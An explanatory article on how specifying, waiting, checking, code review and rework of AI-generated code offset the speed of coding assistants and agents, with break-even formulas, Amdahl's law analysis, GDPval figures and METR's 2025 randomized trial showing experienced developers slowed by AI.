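# Review, Debugging and Rework of AI-Generated Code: How Much of the Speedup They Take Back

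## How AI-written code reaches use, and where people spend time on it

AI coding tools write and change software using large language models, which learn to produce text and code from very large collections of both. These tools produce code many times faster than a person can type it. The overhead of AI-written code is all the human time that using it adds. This includes time spent specifying what the code should do, waiting for the tool, checking and correcting the result, and sometimes discarding or reverting it. It also includes the time other people spend weeks later repairing faults that slipped through. How much the tools speed up software work depends on this overhead as well as on how fast they write code.

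AI coding tools come in two kinds. A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first in wide use, and it completed a line or a block at a time. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task by itself. It searches the codebase (the full source code of a program), edits files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. Agents spread from early 2025. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) further divides agents by supervision. Some work while the developer watches and approves; others work alone, often on a remote machine, and return a finished proposal. This division depends more on how an agent is used than on its technology, since Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run either way.

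### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose users of an accounting program complain that the spreadsheet it exports leaves out the last invoice of the month.

The team records the complaint as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks where developers discuss what the program ought to do. A developer who means to write the fix by hand reads the issue, looks for the faulty code and settles the details along the way, such as whether an invoice stamped midnight on the 31st belongs to this month or the next. Little of this needs writing down, because the same person decides and codes. That remains true with an assistant, but an agent works from the written request and fills the gaps with guesses. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents. One of them writes a plan that covers the situation, the criteria for success and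 what to watch out for. Another revises the plan repeatedly with the AI before handing over the work. Other developers start from a thin request and specify more as they check the results, a habit that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes from earlier research on coding sessions.

The next step is writing the code. By hand, the developer changes the line that cuts the month off too early, runs the program and checks the result. With an assistant, suggested code appears at the cursor, and the developer takes a moment to read each suggestion before accepting, editing or ignoring it. With an agent, the developer doesn't have to type any code. Park and colleagues find that while the agent works, people either monitor it, reading its reasoning and file changes as they appear and stopping the run if it goes wrong, or turn to something else while they wait. One participant plans the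 next task, while another might watch YouTube. The time lost to waiting therefore depends on what the developer does meanwhile and how much effort it takes to return to the task. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) now works on two or three problems at once to fill the wait.

An agent may also stop to ask the developer for permission before running a command or opening a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats approving these actions as a separate job from checking code. The separation makes sense because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

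Next the developer checks the work. Someone who wrote the fix by hand would already know what is in it, but someone who gave the task to an agent has to learn this by reading the diff (the display of which lines changed), running the tests and trying out the export. Park and colleagues built their account on Sheridan's older framework for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots, which treated judging the result as part of monitoring. The developers they watched treated it as a separate stage. One described it as looking for the gap between intent and result, because no plan captures everything the developer intends. In the accounting program, the agent might have repaired the export by altering a date function that the tax report also uses, breaking the tax report, which nobody had thought to mention. A developer who notices can instruct the agent again or correct the code by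 hand, and must then check the result again. If the whole approach was wrong, the developer discards the run and returns to the plan.

Automated tests catch part of this. A test is a small program that runs the code on known input and compares the output with the right answer. A careful developer adds one for the missing invoice so that the bug cannot return unnoticed. Agents write and run tests themselves and keep working on failures, which spares the developer many trivial errors. A person still has to judge the tests, because an agent that has misread the midnight question may well write a test that contains the same misreading and therefore passes.

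The fix now has to leave the developer's own workspace. Developers save their work as commits, which are sets of related changes with a short description. They make these commits on a branch, a separate line of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. On GitHub, a widely used platform for shared code, a pull request brings together the description, the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks. A person who codes by hand opens a pull request once satisfied with the work, but an agent working alone can open one before anyone has looked at the code. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes how a developer assigns the issue to the agent, which then creates a branch, opens a draft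 pull request, adds commits to it and requests a review when it has finished. A single reading can then replace both the author's check and the colleague's review, or two people can each assume that the other has checked the code.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a pull request before it enters the shared codebase. Google requires this for almost every change. The reviewer comments on particular lines and the author revises, sometimes over several rounds. A change at Google needs approval on three points: that it does what its author claims and another engineer can follow it, that the owners of that part of the codebase want it there, and that it follows the conventions of the programming language. Google values review more for keeping code understandable to the people who will maintain it than for catching bugs, and it also values the knowledge that passes between author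 and reviewer. A person would therefore still have reasons to read a change even if it were proven to work.

The engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that this arrangement worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, though nobody had planned it that way. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. The reviewer may also have nobody who can answer questions about the change. Someone who fixed the date function by hand knows why it changed, but someone who only skimmed an agent's work may not, and then the reviewer is the first person to study the code. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, calls this kind of neglect a lack of author stewardship. Osmani says that how closely a change should be read depends on the damage a fault could do, how long the code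 is expected to last and how many people need to understand it. A tax report that thousands of firms rely on needs much closer reading than a prototype that its only user will delete next week.

Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared codebase. Teams can have GitHub do this automatically once a change has met every requirement. If they close the request unmerged instead, most of the time spent on it is lost. Before customers can use merged code, the team packages it into a release, a numbered version of the program, and deploys it, which means installing it where customers will run it. AI coding tools have changed this end of the process least. When Demirer and colleagues map tools to stages, they give neither assistants nor agents any part in releases.

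The last stage is repair. If the fault in the tax report got through, an accountant may find it in January. The team can then revert the change (undo it after the merge) or write a second fix, and somebody has to trace the cause through code that perhaps no one ever knew well. Analysts often look for such trouble in churn, the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it. GitClear (2024), a firm that analyses code histories, counts lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. This measure is rough because it counts polishing a good draft the same as replacing a bad one. It would also miss the fault in the tax report, because nobody touched that code until January.

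### The parts of the overhead

Hand-written code needs specifying, reviewing and repairing too, so an hour of code review is not overhead merely because a machine wrote the code. Only the time that the use of AI adds counts. It falls into these parts:

| Part | What people do | Who spends the time |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Write out goals, limits and criteria that a person coding by hand could keep in mind | The developer |
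| Waiting | Sit idle, or switch to another task and back | The developer |
| Supervising | Watch the run, answer questions, approve actions | The developer |
| Checking | Read and try out unfamiliar code | The developer |
| Correcting | Instruct the agent again, fix the code by hand, or discard it and start over | The developer |
| Code review | Read more pull requests, or longer and stranger ones, and discuss them | Colleagues, and the developer who replies |
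| Handling automated checks | Find out why a check failed, dismiss false alarms, judge the tests | The developer and reviewers |
| Reverting and repairing | Undo merged changes, trace faults, put right the damage | Whoever maintains the code later |
| Upkeep | Write and revise standing instructions for agents | The developer or the team |

Upkeep differs a little from the rest because an hour spent on a file of project rules may save correction on many later tasks. The work in the lower half of the table is easier to overlook. Timing only the developer captures specifying and checking, but misses the afternoon a colleague spends on review and the time the accountant spends in January.

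Total time can also rise while time per change stays the same. If a team merges three times as many pull requests and each still takes the usual twenty minutes to review, colleagues spend three times as long reviewing. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the value of the additional changes.

Demirer and colleagues express the dependence on human checking as a formula. When AI produces the output of a stage and a person reviews it, the usable amount is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the quantity the AI produces, *h* is the human time spent on review, and *φ* is the quantity a person can review per unit of time. If agents produce ten changes in a day and a reviewer has two hours and can review four changes an hour, only eight of the ten are usable. Faster generation raises *a*, but the usable number stays at eight. More reliable code could raise *φ* if people can safely read it more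 quickly.

AI can also shorten the stages around writing code, which can offset some of the time spent on review and rework. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used agents to draft requirements and search logs, and one used them to catch up on changes to the codebase after paternity leave.

### Time, code, finished software and value

People often confuse four quantities when they make claims about AI and programming. Time per task is how long a person takes to do a piece of work with and without AI. Volume of code is the number of lines, commits or pull requests. Finished software is the fixes and features that are in use. Value is what that software is worth to the people who wanted it.

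Code volume is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. An agent may write two hundred lines where a person would have written forty, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that longer or more complex contributions are not necessarily more valuable. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, therefore measure code volume separately from finished work, which they count in issues resolved (a team resolves an issue once the code is deployed) and whole projects completed. Extra code may contain errors, or it may work but never be deployed. Counts of finished work are also imperfect, because issues range in size from a misspelt label to a new payment system.

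Time per task seems a more reliable measure, but people choose different tasks once they have AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, gives a worked example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now finish four documents and eight pull requests.

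The old day's tasks take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, a gain of 33%. The new day's tasks take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the formula METR uses for illustration, it rises by about 41%. When the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, the gains are 67% on the old day's tasks, 200% on the new day's tasks and 124% in value. This ordering assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know what AI speeds up, and METR accepts that it could reverse in practice. The example counts only the engineer's own hours, so ten more minutes of a colleague's time on each of the eight pull requests would leave all three percentages unchanged.

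METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR's (2026) spring survey of technical workers gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which is slow to build without AI, quick to build with it, and not very important to the project. AI saves time on such a dashboard only compared with building it by hand, which nobody would have done. The survey defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Value in this sense is closer than speed to a person's contribution to AI research, but respondents find it harder to judge.

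### Why the net gain matters for AI research

AI companies use their own AI tools to write the software they need to build new models. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Better tools could therefore bring the next models sooner, and those models would in turn be better tools. Only the net time saved, after review, debugging and rework, speeds up this loop. If a researcher saves an hour writing an experiment but spends it finding out why the results are wrong, the next model comes no sooner. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, as Kwa (2026) notes. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part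 of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the unchanged parts allow.

Forecasts based on such figures need to account for which tools the figures describe. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of twelve hours a year after that. In May 2026 METR wrote that agents could already complete some projects of days to weeks on their own, so they can do at least that much at the end of the year. In METR's early 2025 trial, most developers who used AI chose the code editor Cursor Pro or the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, as Fortune reported, and the trial's figures apply to those tools. An agent that works through a twelve-hour task may make fewer mistakes per line, but it leaves far more unfamiliar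 code to read.

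## The arithmetic: when checking and fixing cancel the time saved

Suppose a developer could fix the accounting program's missing invoice by hand in *H* minutes, but gives the job to a coding agent. Some costs arise whatever happens: *s* minutes to specify the work, *w* to wait and *c* to check the result. With probability *p* the result is right and the work ends there. If it is wrong, the check catches the error with probability *d*, and the developer spends *r* minutes on rework. If the check misses the error, somebody later spends *L* minutes putting things right. The expected time is

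*s* + *w* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

and the speedup is *H* divided by this sum.

### One task in minutes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the fix takes 60 minutes by hand. With the agent, specifying takes 5 minutes, waiting 5 and checking 15. The agent is right 70% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors. A caught error means doing the whole job by hand (60 minutes), and a missed one adds 120 minutes of work later. Three minutes of checking per minute of waiting is plausible, since a practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that manual review takes three to four times as long as generation.

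5 + 5 + 15 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120) = 25 + 0.3 × 66 = 44.8 minutes

The speedup is 60 / 44.8, or 1.34x. The agent works twelve times faster than the developer, but the whole task gets only about a third faster. This calculation assumes that the hand-written fix would have been right. If people make errors too, the time spent dealing with those errors should be added to the 60.

The 44.8 minutes is an average over three outcomes. In 70 cases out of 100, the developer finishes in 25 minutes. In 27 cases, the check turns up an error and the job takes 85 minutes, longer than it would have by hand. In the last three, the job seems to be done after 25 minutes but later takes another 120. Averaging the speedups of the individual tasks would give 1.88x, which is much too high because it lets a quick success outweigh a long failure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring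 the time that AI saves, recommends comparing total hours with AI to total hours without it, as a manager would.

Suppose first that the developer catches every error and redoes the work by hand. Using the agent then breaks even when 25 + (1 − *p*) × 60 = 60, so *p* = 25/60, or about 42%. To save time, the agent has to be right more often than (*s* + *w* + *c*) / *H*, the time spent specifying, waiting and checking divided by the time the work takes by hand. With the imperfect check and the two-hour repair, the threshold rises to 47%.

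At the other extreme, an agent that is always right brings the time down to 25 minutes. That is a speedup of 2.4x, and it goes no higher while the developer keeps specifying, waiting and checking for as long as before. Even instant generation would raise it only to 3x. (When a developer can safely stop checking depends on how rare the errors are and how much they cost.)

Faster checking can save as much time as a more accurate agent. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to 5 or halving the error rate from 30% to 15% each brings the expected time to about 35 minutes. If the check instead takes 35 minutes, perhaps because the code is unfamiliar and hard to try out, the total reaches 65 minutes, and doing the job by hand would have been faster. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) explains the mixed evidence on coding assistants similarly, with gains where checking is easy and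 losses where it is hard.

### Whose minutes count

Of the 44.8 minutes, the developer spends 41.2 on average. The other 3.6 are the expected time spent on missed errors, possibly by a colleague. If the developer skips the check and hands over the agent's output as is, the developer's own time drops to 10 minutes, an apparent speedup of 6x. But 30% of the results are then wrong, and later repairs bring the total to 46 minutes, slightly more than with the check.

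Lijo calls the first way of counting the stopwatch view and the second the ledger view. Since nobody can say in general how much time an error wastes, Lijo proposes reporting the break-even point, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that get through. With checking, the example saves 18.8 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so the agent saves time overall as long as a missed error wastes less than about 627 minutes. A mislabelled column in a spreadsheet probably wastes less than that, but a wrong tax report sent to thousands of firms would waste far more.

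Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. The worker weighs success against effort, but the employer values both differently. The researchers prove that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can abruptly switch the worker's best choice between working by hand, delegating with a check and delegating without one. Some workers then serve the employer worse than they did before AI, even though they behave rationally and judge the tool accurately.

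### A measured version of the account

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates most of these quantities for office work. Experienced professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers then calculated how long an expert would need to run the model, review its output and, if it fell short, do the task by hand. In a second scenario, the expert keeps asking the model to try again.

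| Model | Output preferred to the expert's | Speedup, ignoring review | Speedup, one try, then by hand | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models but the only one that makes the expert slower. According to Lijo, the expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one, so by the break-even rule a model has to succeed about 28% of the time to be worth trying. GPT-4o succeeds much less often than that, and o4-mini only slightly more often. When a model's success rate is below the threshold, retrying loses more time, because the expert has to review each new attempt.

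The calculation understates the models' usefulness in two ways. It counts every output that the graders did not prefer as useless, although other experts who re-examined GPT-5's failures most often judged them "acceptable but subpar". It also assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues expect people to improve their instructions. It overstates the models' usefulness in other ways, by leaving out the time to write the request, assuming that review catches every mistake and ignoring the harm from catastrophic ones.

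Lijo recalculates GPT-5's one-try figure by assuming that repairing a failed output takes anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo. The speedup then lies between 1.12x and 3.56x. These are models from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably fall higher in that range. Greater accuracy alone could not raise the speedup above 3.56x, because that figure already assumes that fixing takes no time. Going higher would require faster review. Software may have an advantage here, because automated tests can do some of the checking that an expert must do by eye on a legal memo.

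### From one task to the whole job

Developers also attend meetings, design systems and answer colleagues. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned parallel computers, gives the effect on the whole. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*]

Suppose coding is 40% of the job and the agent speeds it up by 1.34x, as in the example. The whole job then takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 1.34 = 0.90 of its former time, a speedup of 1.11x. If colleagues also spend extra time reviewing the agent's pull requests, equal to 5% of the original total, the speedup drops to 1.05x, and at about 10% it disappears. If coding took no time at all, the speedup would be 1 / 0.6 = 1.67x, or 1.54x with the same 5% of extra review.

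The assumed 40% matters a lot, and studies disagree about the true share, partly because they define coding differently. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers reported spending about 11% of their week coding and 9% debugging. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported 29% for writing code, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests, a total of 53%. The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares and leaves out any extra review.

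| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share 1.34x faster | 10x faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (coding in *Time Warp*) | 1.03x | 1.11x | 1.12x |
| 29% (writing code, 21 developers) | 1.08x | 1.35x | 1.41x |
| 40% (the illustration) | 1.11x | 1.56x | 1.67x |
| 53% (writing, debugging and testing, 21 developers) | 1.16x | 1.91x | 2.13x |

For someone who spends 11% of their time coding, going from a tenfold speedup to an infinite one saves about another 1% of their total time. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes this effect from inside a large organisation, where even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest gains across the development process. This is an insider's observation rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the table.

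Amdahl's law treats the rest of the job as fixed, which is doubtful for software. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 78 professionals, observed for 3,148 hours, who spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. AI can shorten this work by explaining old code, and can lengthen it by producing code that nobody on the team wrote. In AI research, faster coding also doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so forecasts there need a fuller model of how research gets done.

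### One check for several steps

The account so far has one check per delegated task, but developers partly choose what counts as a task. They could ask an agent to find a bug, check the answer, ask for a fix, check that, and then ask for a test and a description of the change. Or they could request everything at once and check only the end result.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model around this choice. Work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand or let AI do it and review the output, or the AI can pass its output straight to the next AI step with no review in between. They call a run of AI steps with a single human check at the end a chain. If *t* is the human time needed to request and check the last step once, and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the chances that the AI gets each step right, the expected human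 time for a chain is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Suppose a task has four steps, and each request and its check together take 8 minutes. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking the steps separately takes an average of 4 × 8 / 0.9, or about 36 minutes, including retries. Chaining all four steps in one request succeeds only 66% of the time but takes about 12 minutes on average, because the developer checks once per attempt instead of four times. At 60% per step, the chain succeeds 13% of the time and takes 62 minutes, compared with 53 for separate checks.

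The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that failures are independent, that the person repeats the whole chain until it works, and that every attempt takes the same amount of time. It also assumes that the final check takes no longer after ten steps than after one and, implicitly, that it catches every bad result. An agent that misreads the request will probably misread it again on the next attempt, so real retries may do worse than the formula suggests.

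Under these assumptions, the order of the steps matters as well as the number that AI can do. In one of the paper's examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds at easy steps but succeeds at hard ones only one time in ten. With ten steps that alternate between easy and hard, the best plan takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, one chain covers them all and the total is 26. Including a step that a person would do better can even save time, because handing it back to a person breaks the chain and adds another check.

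Gains also come unevenly as AI improves. Another example has a short, skilled step that AI finds hard, followed by a long, simple one. AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and costs reflect wages as well as time. Below a quality of 0.25, the firm does best without AI, at a cost of 18, so improvements in AI don't lower the cost. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, AI takes over the simple step and the cost declines gradually to 12.5. Beyond that point, the firm does best by chaining both steps, and the cost falls steeply towards 2. The cost never jumps, but the best way of working changes abruptly at each threshold, and so does the value of further improvement.

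Demirer, Horton and colleagues draw three predictions from the model. Steps done by AI should be next to each other. AI should do fewer steps in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered. And AI should do a given step more often when it also does the neighbouring steps. To test these predictions, they combined a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations with ratings of which tasks suit AI and with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. They used GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in order.

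All three predictions find some support:

- Runs of AI-executed tasks average 1.45 tasks, longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.
- Occupations with more scattered AI-suitable tasks use AI for fewer of them, although the result disappears under a stricter definition of suitability.
- A task is 12 percentage points likelier to go to AI when AI does the task just before or just after it. This shrinks to 4 or 5 points when the comparison is limited to similar tasks.

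The evidence covers where people use AI and doesn't measure how much time they save. Runs average only 1.45 tasks, which is very short for a chain, and the data don't show whether anyone checked the intermediate results. When the test of neighbouring tasks is limited to work classified as automated in Anthropic's data, the effects are smaller and often statistically insignificant. Similar tasks may also cluster for reasons unrelated to checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

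For code, the most questionable assumption is that the final check takes the same effort however much work came before it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) instead assumes that a person has to inspect some fraction of the output, so doubling the size of the task roughly doubles the human effort. In this model, better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but the total keeps growing with the size of the task until the agent needs no help at all. The paper's simulations are built on these assumptions, so they do not test them.

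Which assumption fits depends on how the developer checks the code. Trying out the invoice export takes the same few minutes whether the agent edited one file or five. But to notice that the agent has altered a date function the tax report relies on, the developer has to read the changes, which takes longer as they grow. Chains should therefore save the most time where a test or a quick trial is enough to show whether the code works. Long chains also need very reliable steps. Liang calculates that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a hundred in a row only 37% of the time.

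### What the simple sums leave out

The time account counts the five-minute wait for the agent as lost time. If the developer does equally useful work during the wait, the task takes 39.8 minutes of their time instead of 44.8, and the speedup rises to 1.51x. If the developer gets distracted and comes back ten minutes after the agent has finished, the speedup falls to 1.09x. Running more agents at once can fill the wait but doesn't reduce the other 39.8 minutes, so a person with unlimited agents would still complete only about twelve such tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with eight by hand. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users in a month of Claude Code data ran only one or two agents at a time.

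The account also holds only if someone would otherwise have done the task by hand, which is not true of Cadillac tasks such as the researcher's dashboard. Epoch AI therefore treats the time saved on engineers' actual output as an upper bound. Suppose the dashboard would take five hours by hand but is worth only one hour of anyone's time. If it takes 44.8 minutes with an agent, the apparent saving is more than four hours, but the real gain is about 15 minutes. For this and other reasons, METR (2026) warns in an analysis of coding-agent transcripts that people who finish their AI-assisted tasks ten times faster probably do not create ten times the value.

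Extra tasks are also a benefit, though. Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a fixed amount of work gets done. Liang contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes how much more work fits into the same time. If a team uses agents to clear a backlog of small, routine bugs, timing its old workload would not measure that gain.

Finally, both sums count only minutes of work, not the time a change spends in a queue. Suppose a team opens ten pull requests a day and can review eight. After 20 working days, 40 are waiting, although each takes no longer to write or review than before. The invoice fix that took 45 minutes would then wait a working week for its review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that such a backlog absorbs the gains individual developers make.

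## The developer's own time: prompting, waiting, checking and correcting

Measuring how AI changes the time developers spend requires timing the same kind of work with and without it. METR did this between February and June 2025 in a randomized controlled trial, with each task assigned at random to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown is likely but its size is very uncertain. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. A follow-up experiment with later tools points towards a speedup, but flaws in the experiment make it hard to tell how large.

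### The trial of early 2025

METR paid sixteen developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway. The developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, ideally none longer than two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, METR then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 of the completed tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Claude models in Cursor, which has a built-in chat and agent. Because the developers wrote their lists before the coin toss, being allowed to use AI could not lead them to add tasks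 they would never have done by hand.

The developers logged their working time up to the pull request, plus any time they later spent on changes a reviewer asked for. The trial therefore includes the author's share of the overhead but not the reviewer's.

To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The proportional change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Including the forecast matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a slowdown of 34%.

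Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, this means they expected to need 46 minutes with it, needed about 71, and afterwards thought they had needed 48.

### Where the minutes went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and had usable recordings for 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output and read it. They also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

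On a 71-minute task, those shares come to roughly six minutes and three minutes. Together they are less than the 11 extra minutes, which is already net of any coding time AI saved. The rest of the lost time must have gone to other activities, such as writing prompts and sitting idle. Even instant generation would have saved only about three minutes, not enough to eliminate the slowdown.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes the AI proposed in Cursor. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and writing the code by hand. This is the 85-minute outcome in the accounting example, where the developer spends time on both the agent's attempt and the manual fix.

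Another participant, the only active maintainer of a project that rebuilds much of a web browser in JavaScript, expected a batch of tests to take an hour. With AI it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The agent didn't follow the conventions of the neighbouring test files, so the maintainer had to keep checking its work and refining the prompt. It eventually produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but then it went wrong again, and the maintainer had to open a new session and paste the prompt back in. The maintainer's estimates for tasks without AI were also sometimes far off, in both directions, so AI may not explain the whole overrun. But the account shows how a developer can lose hours to small corrections because no single one seems reason enough to stop and write the code by hand.

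### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI gave them little help. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI sometimes made stray edits in unrelated files. Its output was often unreliable. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it. Finally, the developers overestimated AI, so they kept using it where it slowed them down.

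Familiarity matters because it lets a developer do the work faster by hand. By the break-even rule, if specifying, waiting and checking take 25 minutes, an expert who could write the fix in 30 minutes saves time only if the agent is right more than about 83% of the time. For a newcomer who would need two hours, the threshold is about 21%, although a newcomer would probably take longer to check the result.

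The trial data fit this account. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they had done many times before. It could help a lot with unfamiliar ones. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a commit) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern moderate, because 246 tasks are too few for firm conclusions about subgroups.

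Inexperience with the tools does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as the others, and the developers did not improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with the program. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, which might mean that the skill takes a long time to build, or might be peculiar to that person.

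The slowdown doesn't seem to come from developers doing more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who said their tasks had grown showed less slowdown than the rest, when they should have shown more if larger tasks were the cause. Poor first drafts don't account for the slowdown either. After review, developers spent an average of another 15 minutes on a task with AI and 9 minutes on a task without it, and this difference could also be due to chance.

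### Feeling faster

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time overall, but they were right about where it helped most. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third or more of their time, and it slowed them more on tasks where they expected less help. Outside experts also misjudged the overall effect. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

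Developers may make this mistake because work with AI takes less effort and they confuse effort with time. The evidence is mixed, since some developers found the work easier with AI and others noticed no difference. The browser project's maintainer enjoyed trying to get the agent to do everything, especially on repetitive tasks, but did not think it was quicker. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they presumably got something out of it. Developers also can't easily judge how much time they saved when they don't see how long the same task would have taken by hand.

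A developer's belief that AI saves time is therefore weak evidence that it does. In METR's 2026 survey, its own technical staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial. The size of the error may well differ for other people and tools, so subtracting a fixed amount from every self-reported saving would not correct it.

### Why earlier trials found speedups

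Most earlier experiments had found that AI makes developers faster or increases their output. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Paradis and colleagues ran a trial at Google, which *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes as giving 96 engineers a complex task typical of large companies. Cui and colleagues studied the everyday work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company.

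| Trial | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A small program written from scratch | Time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task at Google | Time | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work at three companies | Pull requests completed | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Tasks in the developers' own open-source projects | Time | 19% longer |

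The earlier trials mostly used older models than METR's trial and still found gains, so weaker tools can't explain the difference. Some of it comes from the choice of task. A basic web server is a favourable case for AI because language models are trained on many similar programs, there is no existing code to fit in with, and Peng and colleagues gave the developers automated tests that showed when the program worked. The AI is therefore likely to get the code right, and checking it takes almost no time.

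Cui and colleagues measured a 26% rise in pull requests. Developers with AI may split the same work into more pull requests, so the amount of finished software may have risen by less than 26%, or not at all.

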